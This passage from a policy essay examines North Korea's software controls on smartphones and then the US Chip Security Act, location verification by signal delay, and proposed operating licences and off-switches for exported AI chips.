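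In 2016 even the signature check depended on individual apps: the picture gallery, music player and text editor each had to call it. *Project Reveal*, a later study of a phone and a tablet by Williams and Schiess, found that the check had moved deeper into the operating system, where it covers everything the device does. A phone now checks each file as it arrives and deletes any that fail.

North Korea now also uses software to impose limits it once imposed by leaving out radios. It disabled Wi-Fi on its phones in 2014, after people had used it to reach the internet, and the menu option remained but did nothing. Wi-Fi later returned on the Taeyang 8321 tablet, which can join only one network, in central Pyongyang. The user needs an approved device, a special SIM card, a username and a password, and cannot search for other networks.

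The newest phones may have stronger protection in their firmware. Williams and Schiess could not read the memory of the Pyongyang 2425, a phone released in 2019, so they could examine it only from the outside.

Still, a determined state evidently needs very little special hardware for this kind of control. All the handsets in 38 North's 2026 survey appear to come from Chinese manufacturers, and the North Korean brands install their own modified version of Android after delivery. The phones use cheap parts and processors from MediaTek or Unisoc, two large suppliers to ordinary phone makers, according to Kahan's ynet report (2026) on a Washington Post investigation. Williams (2026) reports in *North Korea Taps India for Smartphones* that one brand recently seems to have bought a model from India instead. Foreign governments could hardly prevent this system by refusing to export surveillance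 chips, because it doesn't use any.

North Korea's first smartphones had no signature check. Between 2012 and 2014, the authorities pushed owners to install an update that added one, probably because people were watching forbidden films on their phones. Vinge's regulators had to wait for old chips to wear out, but a government that controls software updates can impose much of the same control on phones people already own.

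Such modest technical protection can be enough in North Korea because most people have no internet access, few own a computer, and tampering with a phone is a crime. A government trying to restrain a foreign company that has its own engineers and laboratories could not count on any of these conditions, and would need much better tamper resistance in the chip.

### Films, slang and files from friends

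The main target of these controls is South Korean entertainment. Every month, activists smuggle in thousands of USB sticks and memory cards loaded with dramas, pop songs and news, according to the BBC's *North and South Korea are in an underground war*. Even a romantic drama can contradict the government's claim that southerners are poor and oppressed, because it shows ordinary people in high-rise flats and good restaurants.

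The phones also change what people type. Daily NK, a news service based in Seoul, had a phone smuggled out in late 2024, and the BBC examined it. When the user typed a South Korean variant of a word, the phone replaced it with the North Korean one. The Wall Street Journal tested a different model, the Haeyang 701, in August 2026. According to Chae's report for the Korean site Wikitree (2026), that phone replaced South Korea's official name with the words "banned word", expanded a slang term for "boyfriend" that is common in South Korean dramas, and automatically put Kim Jong Un's name in bold.

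A censor who controls a person's device can reach private notes that the person never meant to send, which is impossible for a censor who can only block messages sent over the network.

The signature rule restricts users' own files as well as foreign media. A text file written on one Woolim will not open on another, so two friends cannot exchange a petition or a recipe this way. For a government worried about organised opposition, this may matter more than blocking foreign dramas, although the published research covers the dramas much more.

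### Inspectors and penalties

Officials link each phone to a person before its owner first uses it. An escapee who reached South Korea in 2017 told Williams and Schiess that he needed stamps from the local police and the security agency, and that approval took about three months. The procedure has reportedly become faster since. Mobile carriers' apps now require facial recognition from people who subscribe online, according to Daily NK's *A rare look at North Korea's official smartphone apps* (2024).

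The device itself also has to pass inspection. One tablet carried two stickers from 2018, the first from the Publication Censorship Bureau and the second, dated five weeks later, from the agency that supervises radio equipment. The first sticker probably approved the software, and the second probably approved the hardware. North Korea has long treated imported radios and televisions similarly, requiring physical changes that make foreign broadcasts hard to receive.

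Inspectors also check devices at random. Grunow and Schiess, drawing on other people's research, list inspectors ranging from schoolteachers to special security units, who could use Trace Viewer to find forbidden activity within minutes. Kang Gyuri, who escaped by boat in late 2023, told the BBC that "youth crackdown squads" had confiscated her phone and searched her text messages for South Korean expressions. Daily NK reports that enforcers also search homes.

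A 2020 law imposes forced labour on people who install a "phone manipulation program". Anyone whose phone lacks the state's blocking software faces a fine of 50,000 to 100,000 won. For comparison, a television set shown on state TV that year cost 264,000 won. People who smuggle or distribute South Korean programmes, or organise a group to watch them, can face execution.

These penalties make up for limits in the technology. A signature check does nothing about an unmodified foreign phone, so the law makes owning one dangerous. The screenshots deter people only because they may be punished for what the pictures show. *Digital Architecture of Control* (Baek, 2024) treats surveillance technology and restrictive laws as parts of one system of deterrence.

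Kang's account suggests that fear of punishment changed behaviour in a way that the signature check alone had not. She said almost everyone she knew watched South Korean programmes, even though phones had been checking signatures for years. After the crackdown began in 2020, she and her friends discussed the programmes only with people they were very close to. The head of the group behind Daily NK told the BBC that foreign media used to be sold in markets, but that people can now get it only from those they trust. However, Kim also built new border fences during the pandemic, which made smuggling harder, so nobody can say how much each measure contributed.

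### What a few smuggled devices can show

Grunow and Schiess warned their audience that they had never visited North Korea, and that what they said about the country was mostly speculation or came from other publications. Their findings about the tablet's software are much firmer but come from a single model. *Project Reveal* covers two more devices. The Stimson Center, which publishes 38 North, interviewed 40 escapees and surveyed 100 current residents for *Digital Surveillance in North Korea*, but that report contains little about phones, which *Project Reveal* covers.

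Recent press examinations provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because several used phones from the same source. Daily NK supplied the BBC's phone and the two that a popular YouTube channel tested in 2025, one of them a Haeyang 701, according to Evertiq (2025), an electronics news site. Daily NK's parent organisation sends USB sticks into North Korea and so has an interest in the subject, though that is no reason to think it altered the phones. Other engineers have trouble checking the findings. A Calendify summary of a later congress talk includes a complaint that people who obtain North Korean technology hesitate to release it.

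The accounts also disagree about when the devices take screenshots. The Woolim took one whenever the user opened an app. Williams and Schiess describe screenshots at random times, and Fortune (2025) reports that the BBC's phone took one every five minutes. The software may vary between models and years. Owners of newer phones can see when each screenshot was taken but cannot open the image.

The biggest gap in public knowledge is what officials do with this material. 38 North wrote in March 2026 that it was "unclear how these screenshots are used". *Project Reveal* found no evidence that the state was exploiting data about people's communications on a large scale. An inspector holding the phone can read the log, but it is not publicly known whether phones send it anywhere or whether anyone has gone to prison because of it.

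There is also little evidence of remote shutdown. The state runs the network and can presumably cut off a subscriber, but the controls that researchers have documented block and record users' activity. Hou (2026) reports in *North Korean smartphone stops working when taken to South, Chinese blogger says* that a Chinese blogger said in October 2026 that a North Korean phone had turned orange and started rebooting endlessly after he took it to South Korea. That could be a deliberate lock or a fault.

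### With courts and a free press

Most of the technology would work in any country. Signature checks and lists of approved apps are standard on iPhones, and the screenshot log is not difficult to write. So a democratic government that wanted to do the same would not need a special chip.

*More Than Smartphones* (Williams, 2026) reports that North Koreans use their phones to pay bus fares, order medicine and exchange ration coupons, and that even street food stalls in Pyongyang accept electronic payment. Each of these services gives the state more data and makes the phone harder to give up. Walker expected control to spread through useful services like these, and the evidence here supports him, although North Koreans cannot legally choose an uncontrolled phone instead.

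Independent courts would stop much of the enforcement. California normally requires court review before officials cut off a phone, but a North Korean whose phone fails an inspection has no comparable protection. A free press would also help by exposing how the devices work. Foreign researchers began to understand the signature system only about three years after North Korea introduced it. In an open country, engineers could buy the tablet in a shop, take it apart and publish the results within weeks. They would quickly discover the screenshots, but they might not learn who was reading them.

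North Korea is weak evidence that a hardware mandate leads to dictatorship, because its dictatorship came first, by more than half a century. It is better evidence of what a government could do if courts and newspapers stopped restraining it. Such a government would not need a special chip mandated years earlier if it could make phone companies send out an update. Refusing a mandate today therefore gives only limited protection. The government would still have to get the companies to cooperate, and some of them would be foreign. It could skip that step if every phone already had a mandated mechanism and the government held the key.

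## The Chip Security Act: proving where an AI chip is

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would require companies that sell advanced AI chips abroad to have a reliable way to check that nobody has diverted the chips to China or another restricted country. This would give a government far less control over a device than North Korea has over its citizens' phones. The Act was not yet law on 9 December 2026, but it was part of a defence bill that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass within days.

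### How the chips get to China

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how smugglers evade the rules, drawing on Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

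NVIDIA chips worth $1 billion secretly reached China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer. The New York Times found traders in a Shenzhen market openly selling the H100, which export rules bar from China. Singapore has charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips smuggled to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The $1 billion figure is an estimate because the trade is secret, and the charges don't prove the men's guilt, but the open sale of H100s in Shenzhen is hard to explain without smuggling.

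In 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the export rules. Two days earlier, members of the House had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator wants the Commerce Department's letters to NVIDIA, which would show what the government had told the company about possible diversion.

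Senators were also angry about Chinese companies using American chips remotely, which involves no smuggling. In his opening statement, published in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. A location check would not detect this, because the chips are where they should be, so even a perfect Chip Security Act would leave Chinese companies with a way to use them. The Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access.

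### From May 2025 to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification, which means checking that a chip is where its exporter says it is. The 2025 bill would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law, without specifying the method. Opponents called the deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

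The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Act in March 2026. It allowed a year instead of 180 days and accepted inspections of the buyer's premises as an alternative to tracking, as Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. On 28 June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the Act to the defence bill.

Negotiators released the final defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026), on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, reports that the bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. The House Rules Committee was due to consider it on 9 December, and both chambers then had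 to vote. Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, so a measure included in it can get a vote that it might never get on its own, an advantage the Hollings bill of 2002 did not have.

The details below come from Huizenga's June amendment, which the negotiators may have changed. Neither Techkoll nor AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's report, describes the Act's individual clauses.

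### Four ways to comply

Under the amendment, an exporter could comply through periodic inspections, in which auditors visit the buyer's data centre and count the chips. A company could instead attest that all its chips are accounted for, provided it keeps continuous control of them, including their repair and disposal. The company would normally have its headquarters in the United States, so this option would suit an American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia. The amendment also accepts a ping, an exchange of signals between the chip and a server in a known place. The Commerce Department could approve any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

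Only the ping involves the chip, and it would run on secure software or firmware. The amendment does not direct Commerce to order physical changes to hardware for location verification, so the Act need not lead to a hardware mandate. Commerce could let every exporter comply through in-person inspections, or it could require pings in countries where smuggling is common and accept inspections elsewhere.

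Rehman, a blogger who stresses that she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not come as a surprise. A data centre operator who knows the date can prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive at short notice. Unlike a nuclear cheat, who needs to hide something, a chip smuggler would have to cover up missing chips by borrowing others for the day or filling the racks with convincing fakes. That is more work than hiding equipment, but a buyer who has sold thousands of chips to China has the money to do it. An inspector who checks each chip's signed identity, instead of reading labels, would be much harder to fool.

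The amendment covers chips for data centres and exempts those not designed or marketed for them. This answers some of NVIDIA's complaint that related processors are also in medical scanners and game consoles. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States. The timetable is slow:

| Time after the Act becomes law | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to require |
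| 270 days | Commerce publishes proposed rules |
| 1 year | Final rules, and exported chips must comply |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more years | Commerce studies "enhanced" mechanisms |
| Up to 2 years after each study | Commerce may require the enhanced mechanisms |

If the negotiators kept these dates and the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would take effect by December 2027, and the last round of enhanced mechanisms could come as late as 2033. Rehman thinks this timeline is far too long, given how fast AI is advancing. The dates are deadlines, so Commerce could move faster.

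### Measuring distance by delay

A ping is remote attestation with a stopwatch. The server, called a landmark because its position is known, sends the chip a random number to sign and records how long the round trip takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away by fibre. A smuggler might use a faster link, such as a chain of radio towers. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km per second, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. A government that expects people to cheat should use the larger figure.

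Suppose an exporter reports that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and the city has a landmark server. China's nearest province, the island of Hainan, is nearly 1,900 km away. If the chip replies to the server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan or mainland China, though it could be in Singapore or Bangkok.

Now suppose the chip is really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from the server. The reply would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, and about 25 by fibre. The owner could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip look farther away. The chip would look nearer only if the reply arrived before a signal could get to Shenzhen and back. The owner cannot prepare the reply in advance, because the random number is new each time. A second computer in Kuala Lumpur would receive the number quickly but could not sign it, so it would have to forward it to Shenzhen and wait.

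Cables do not run straight, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is close. This works well when China is far away, but Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, and light covers that distance and back in less than a millisecond. A server in Hanoi would have to require a reply faster than that, and a chip across town might fail the test. Inspections would probably work better there.

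Transformer notes that GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, which makes satellite positioning a poor alternative.

The location check works only while the chip's private key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key could copy it to a computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer every ping within a millisecond while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Researchers have extracted such keys from AMD's first secure server processors. If an attack requires opening each chip in a laboratory, it may cost too much to repeat 10,000 times, though a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars would justify some expense. If the attack needs only software, the pings would prove very little. The amendment would have Commerce estimate the cost of large-scale tampering, but only in the later studies, after the first rules are in force.

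### When a chip does not answer

A buyer in China can keep a smuggled chip off the internet, so the smuggler does not have to fake its location. The landmark server then gets no reply, and the chip keeps working.

So the system mainly detects when a chip is absent, and the server cannot distinguish a smuggled chip from one that is in a warehouse or behind a broken cable. Under the amendment, Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, its export control office, when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. To allow for innocent causes, the people responsible would first have reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism. The duty would also cover signs of tampering. Commerce could leave the duty out, but it would then have to ask exporters for the results.

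An alarm like this could still be useful. The bureau has very few people for the job, and a list of missing chips would help them decide where to look. Suppose a shell company acting as a distributor resells 10,000 chips to China. An annual inspection might find the loss months later, when the company no longer exists. Daily pings would show within a day or two that the chips had stopped responding, perhaps before the next shipment left the factory. NVIDIA could cancel that shipment, though it would not get the first one back. The threat of losing future supplies matters much more to an established data centre company than to a shell company set up for one deal.

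### Could NVIDIA do it?

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other American chip companies, joined the lobby group TechNet and others in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider. According to Transformer, they called the tracking requirements "burdensome" in their letter and asked for a review of technical feasibility before any law. In March 2026 the association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

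Foster gives a different account of NVIDIA's position. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips himself, said he had worked through the technical questions with NVIDIA's representatives, who replied, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. This is one supporter's recollection of a private conversation, so it is weak evidence on its own.

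NVIDIA's own products are better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes it as optional software that uses the chips' secure computing features instead of GPS. The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

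On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first session in Congress, NVIDIA made the tool compulsory for some customers. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the rule applies to companies outside the United States that rent out NVIDIA's chips. The location records feed into audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre chips. It said the purpose was to combat "possible smuggling and diversion", as quoted in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Reuters sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

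It is now hard to call location checks infeasible. But NVIDIA's tool does not show that they can defeat a smuggler, because most customers using it so far have had no reason to cheat. And 100,000 chips would fill only ten of the largest shipments that Grunewald describes. NVIDIA's rule also does not cover a shell company that claims to be building a data centre for its own use, since such a company does not rent chips out.

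The cost looks small. Transformer reports IAPS estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that a systematic roll-out could take as little as six months. IAPS also estimates that the world would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers, at about $25,000 each a year. The servers would therefore cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, compared with the $1 billion of chips that reportedly reached China in three months. Researchers have also tested the method on H100 chips using servers rented from Google, so exporters may not need special servers. IAPS favours the idea, and its figures leave out the cost of investigating false alarms, but they would have to be far too low for cost to be the main objection.

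### China's summons and the cost of distrust

NVIDIA's most forceful objection in 2025 was that foreign customers would stop trusting its chips. China showed such distrust on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned the company over the H20, a less powerful chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator complained of "serious security issues" and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely.

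The regulator may have taken this partly from the American debate. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking was already built into NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. He meant that the chips already had the necessary components, such as a private key that lets each chip prove its identity. Using that key to sign a random number does not by itself report the chip's location to anyone. NVIDIA replied with its "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware" statement.

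NVIDIA's denial is consistent with its objection to a mandate. If American law required every exported chip to contain a way for outsiders to track it, NVIDIA could no longer tell foreign buyers that its chips have no such mechanism. It could only say that the mechanism does less than they fear. Buyers would need some way to check this for themselves, such as having independent engineers examine the firmware.

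No published estimate establishes how much the Act would cost in lost sales. Export rules already forbid selling the most advanced chips to China, so the Act cannot cost NVIDIA any legal sales of those chips there. It could reduce sales of the weaker chips that the rules allow, but the summons is poor evidence of how much. The regulator raised its suspicions about the H20 when no such law existed, and Beijing has other reasons to steer Chinese companies towards Chinese chips.

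Buyers in places such as Malaysia and the Gulf states are a better test of whether tracking drives customers away, because they can choose between NVIDIA and a Chinese supplier such as Huawei. Tracking might push some of them towards Huawei, but Transformer judges that Huawei is still far behind in both quality and scale. The historian Chris Miller told the publication that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips were "far better than anything that China can produce domestically". While that remains true, most buyers who want to train or run the best models will probably tolerate a location check. Government buyers might not, especially for military or intelligence work. If Huawei catches up, NVIDIA will lose more sales to buyers who distrust tracking.

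Since 30 November 2026, NVIDIA has been asking the customers who might leave over tracking to accept it. This suggests that it now considers the risk of losing them tolerable, or at least less serious than angering Congress. If rental companies in Malaysia and Singapore start buying from Huawei over the next year or two, the critics will have a much better case.

Huizenga's amendment would require Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year. Commerce could waive the security requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies and certain other conditions were met, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. It could also recommend allowing exports of chips with security mechanisms to more countries, so an exporter might gain more from new markets than it lost from the requirements.

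### A list of everyone's chips

The amendment would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip outside the United States. Most entries would concern lawful customers. Commerce could demand information for the record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips.

Such a list would show the American government how much advanced computing power each foreign company, university and ministry had bought from American suppliers, and where they kept it. This would help investigators trace smuggling networks, but it would also be useful in trade negotiations with allies or to an air force choosing targets. Hackers have found the wiretap systems in American telephone networks, which suggests that a central list like this would attract foreign intelligence services. A breach would not give intruders control of any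 chips, but the government could not make the stolen information secret again.

The ping itself carries a smaller security risk. It requires firmware that answers messages from outside, and that firmware may have flaws. But a program that only signs a number is fairly easy to check, and an intruder who took over a landmark server could lie about where chips were but could not use it to switch them off. The amendment would make Commerce consider whether the enhanced mechanisms introduce new vulnerabilities, a sensible precaution that would be worth extending to the first mechanisms.

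Foreign customers would have little say in any of this. The Act would bind them through their suppliers, and they would most fear losing access to the next generation of chips. The amendment also brings in two sections of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which keep much of the information confidential and exempt decisions from the general law that lets people challenge federal agencies' actions in American courts. A company in Singapore that Commerce wrongly suspected of smuggling might never see the evidence, and would find it hard to contest the decision in court. These limits are normal for American export controls, but the Act would extend them to continuous monitoring of chips after their sale.

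### Does the Act contain a kill switch?

The June amendment does not require a kill switch. One clause says that nothing in the Act may be read to "direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only inside a permitted area. Supporters can fairly cite this clause against anyone who describes the Act as a mandate for remote shutdown.

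It is less clear that the clause forbids a kill switch, because officials may still be free to do what the law does not direct them to do. Under another part of the amendment, Commerce "may" require enhanced mechanisms after its studies. Those studies must cover ways to prevent tampering and any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. A switch that disabled smuggled chips would prevent unauthorised use, so a future Secretary who wanted one could argue that Congress had left the choice open.

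A chip company would answer that Congress had little reason to mention kill switches except to rule them out, and that reading seems the more natural one. Another item on the list says that nothing directs the Secretary to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States, which would make very little sense if the Secretary could do so anyway. But it would have been much safer to write that the Secretary "may not require" a kill switch, particularly in a law that makes it hard to take Commerce to court. The clause also leaves Commerce's existing powers over exports untouched, and Commerce already attaches conditions to export licences.

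Critics therefore have reason to watch the studies, but they overstate the case if they say the Act already contains a kill switch. If Commerce did require one as an enhanced mechanism, the rule would apply when a chip was exported or transferred, so it would not automatically cover chips that foreign customers had already installed. AIAIAI.FYI and Techkoll do not report whether the negotiators kept the kill-switch clause or the studies. If they dropped the clause but kept the studies, critics would have considerably more reason to worry.

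Part of the confusion comes from people arguing about different proposals. Before the Act existed, Foster described to Reuters a bill that would both track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act that Congress took up in 2025 and 2026 dealt mainly with tracking. Foster told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a stricter bill, which would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to provide proof of it before they could connect.

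## Operating licences and off-switches for AI chips

Foster's promised bill takes up a proposal that researchers set out in detail in 2024. An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and a chip without a valid one stops or slows down. A smuggled chip can keep working without responding to location checks, but one that needed a licence would stop being useful within days or weeks. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* noted that the draft Chip Security Act left such measures to later study.

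### Why make a chip stop?

The most immediate reason to require operating licences for AI chips is to enforce export rules. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over 5G mobile networks, describes two recent cases from California. In August 2025 federal prosecutors charged two people with shipping NVIDIA chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia between October 2022 and July 2025. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a server company on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had taken the same route under false paperwork. Investigators reconstructed the shipments from business records months or years later. If the allegations are true, some buyers may have used the chips for nearly three years by then. The chips would have been worth far less to them if they had needed a new licence every month.

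Licences could also help limit the size of training runs. The European Union places extra duties on companies whose AI models took more than 10^25 operations to train. Ansari points out that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check the figures companies report. A regulator that issued a licence for every batch of operations would at least know how many operations it had allowed.

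The most ambitious purpose is to make a pause in AI development enforceable after companies have bought their chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", with which a national regulator or treaty body would renew licences in normal times and could refuse when it judged the risk too high. *The Closing Window* explains why such a pause would have to come before a dangerous model exists. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The files of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so anyone can copy them, and a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

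### From one security module to thousands of locks

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data centre chip. The module would let the chip run only if its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required a licence, the licence was current. CNAS suggested starting with firmware updates for chips bound for places where smuggling was likely. Later chips would show lasting signs of tampering, and eventually they would resist tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections.

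The module would block old firmware, so owners would have to install every security fix, along with any new restriction in the same update. CNAS presented it as an advantage that governments could require the mechanism first and decide later when to use it. People who worry about abuse could fairly object that lawmakers would be approving uses nobody had yet described.

The research organisation RAND proposed a version called offline licensing. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) explains that the chip would perform a certain number of calculations and then need a new licence from its maker or a third party such as the US government. The chip would not need an internet connection, since someone could bring the licence in on a disk. According to Ansari, an unlicensed chip in RAND's scheme would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance,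 so a 30-day job would take more than eight years. Intel already sells a similar service, On Demand, which unlocks extra features on its server processors when the customer pays.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that needs only new firmware. The licence is a small signed file that specifies one chip, a licence number and an allowance. In Petrie's example the allowance is 10^15 clock cycles, or ticks of the processor, which would last about a week or a little longer at one to two billion ticks a second. The chip stores the highest licence number it has used and rejects any licence with the same or a lower number.

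*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using firmware updates to add geofencing, also called region locking, to chips. A chip could establish its position through the delay-based checks that the Chip Security Act would allow, but an error would have much worse consequences for its owner than under a reporting rule. If a chip in Hanoi answered too slowly, a reporting rule might bring an inspector, whereas region locking would stop the chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that such firmware measures would not be perfectly secure, and presents them only as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

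Another kind of switch acts only on command. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a device that disables or slows AI chips when a trusted outside monitor sends it a 64-byte authenticated message. The device could help a company stop its own AI system, but a smuggler would disconnect the monitor. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a fail-closed design for this reason.

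Petrie's later design also avoids relying on a single lock, by putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, all over the chip. Each block checks for authorisation independently and controls a minor but essential job, such as sending a packet of data left or right. Someone who disables one block gains nothing, because the others still stop the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an NVIDIA H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is a tight limit once designers add protection against interference. But even blocks three times as large would take up only 1.5 per cent of the chip, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

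The main version of the security block holds only a public key, which cannot be used to forge a licence. To defeat the block, an attacker would have to alter the circuits of each chip or obtain the key-holder's private key. A location check, by contrast, fails if the owner extracts the chip's own private key.

### One licence, from request to expiry

For a single security block, the cycle goes like this:

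1. The chip powers on with an allowance of zero. The block generates a fresh 128-bit random number and passes it to the owner's computer.
2. The owner sends the number to the key-holder, over the internet or on a storage device.
3. The key-holder, which could be one regulator or several governments acting together, decides whether to approve. If it does, it signs a licence containing the random number and a limit on use.
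4. The block checks the signature with the public key wired into its circuit, and checks that the licence contains the number it has just generated. If both are correct, it adds the limit to its allowance.
5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it authorises.
6. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip can no longer compute correctly. An owner who wants to avoid an interruption has to get the next licence before then.

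The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice or copying it to another chip. It also means that the key-holder cannot issue a licence until the chip requests one. Petrie's earlier design let owners keep a few spare numbered licences so that the chip would not have to stop, but owners could also stockpile them before a pause. To prevent this, Petrie proposed that the regulator demand proof that the owner had used the old licences before it issued more.

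In the later design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, which would give an owner time to repair a broken connection to the key-holder. Long licences do not help after a power cut, because every chip then needs a new one before it can run. If a storm cut off both electricity and communications, the data centre would stay idle after the power came back, until someone had carried the chips' random numbers to the key-holder and returned with new licences.

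Petrie also acknowledges that some owners would dislike having each chip send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers. Companies that keep their data centres off the internet do so to prevent leaks, and they could not tell these numbers from stolen secrets that had been encrypted.

### What a month's licence controls

Suppose an AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and its owner keeps it 40 per cent busy for 30 days. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the total is:

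10^15 × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 10^21 operations

Suppose the key-holder gives each chip a licence for 10^21 operations. A company with 10,000 of these chips would perform about 10^25 operations in a month, which is the EU's threshold.

The company needs new licences to exceed 10^25 operations on those chips. If the key-holder refuses, all 10,000 chips will stop once their current licences run out. A company that had just received its licences could carry on for a month at the same pace, or for about 12 days at full speed. A government that wanted to be able to stop the chips within a day would have to issue daily licences, and every data centre would then depend on the government's servers every day.

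The licence does not control what the operations are for. The company could use them for one large model, a hundred small ones, a climate simulation or answering customers' questions. Software can sometimes tell these apart. Ansari reports that programs have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work.

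The licence also doesn't cap the size of a training run. At the end of the month the company could save its partly trained model, obtain new licences and continue. After six months the run would have used 6 × 10^25 operations. The company could also use 20,000 licensed chips instead of 10,000, or rent some of them from other companies. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a run into smaller jobs could defeat limits on individual chips. To cap a run, the key-holder would have to add up the licences of all the chips that might be working together and find out what they were doing.

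*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several things that could be counted, including arithmetic operations, energy and the data a chip exchanges with its neighbours. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles because every AI chip can already track them. But the clock runs whether the chip is working or waiting for data. A licence for 30 days of clock cycles would allow 10^21 operations at 40 per cent use and about 2.6 × 10^21 at full use, so a regulator that wanted a firm limit would have to assume full use.

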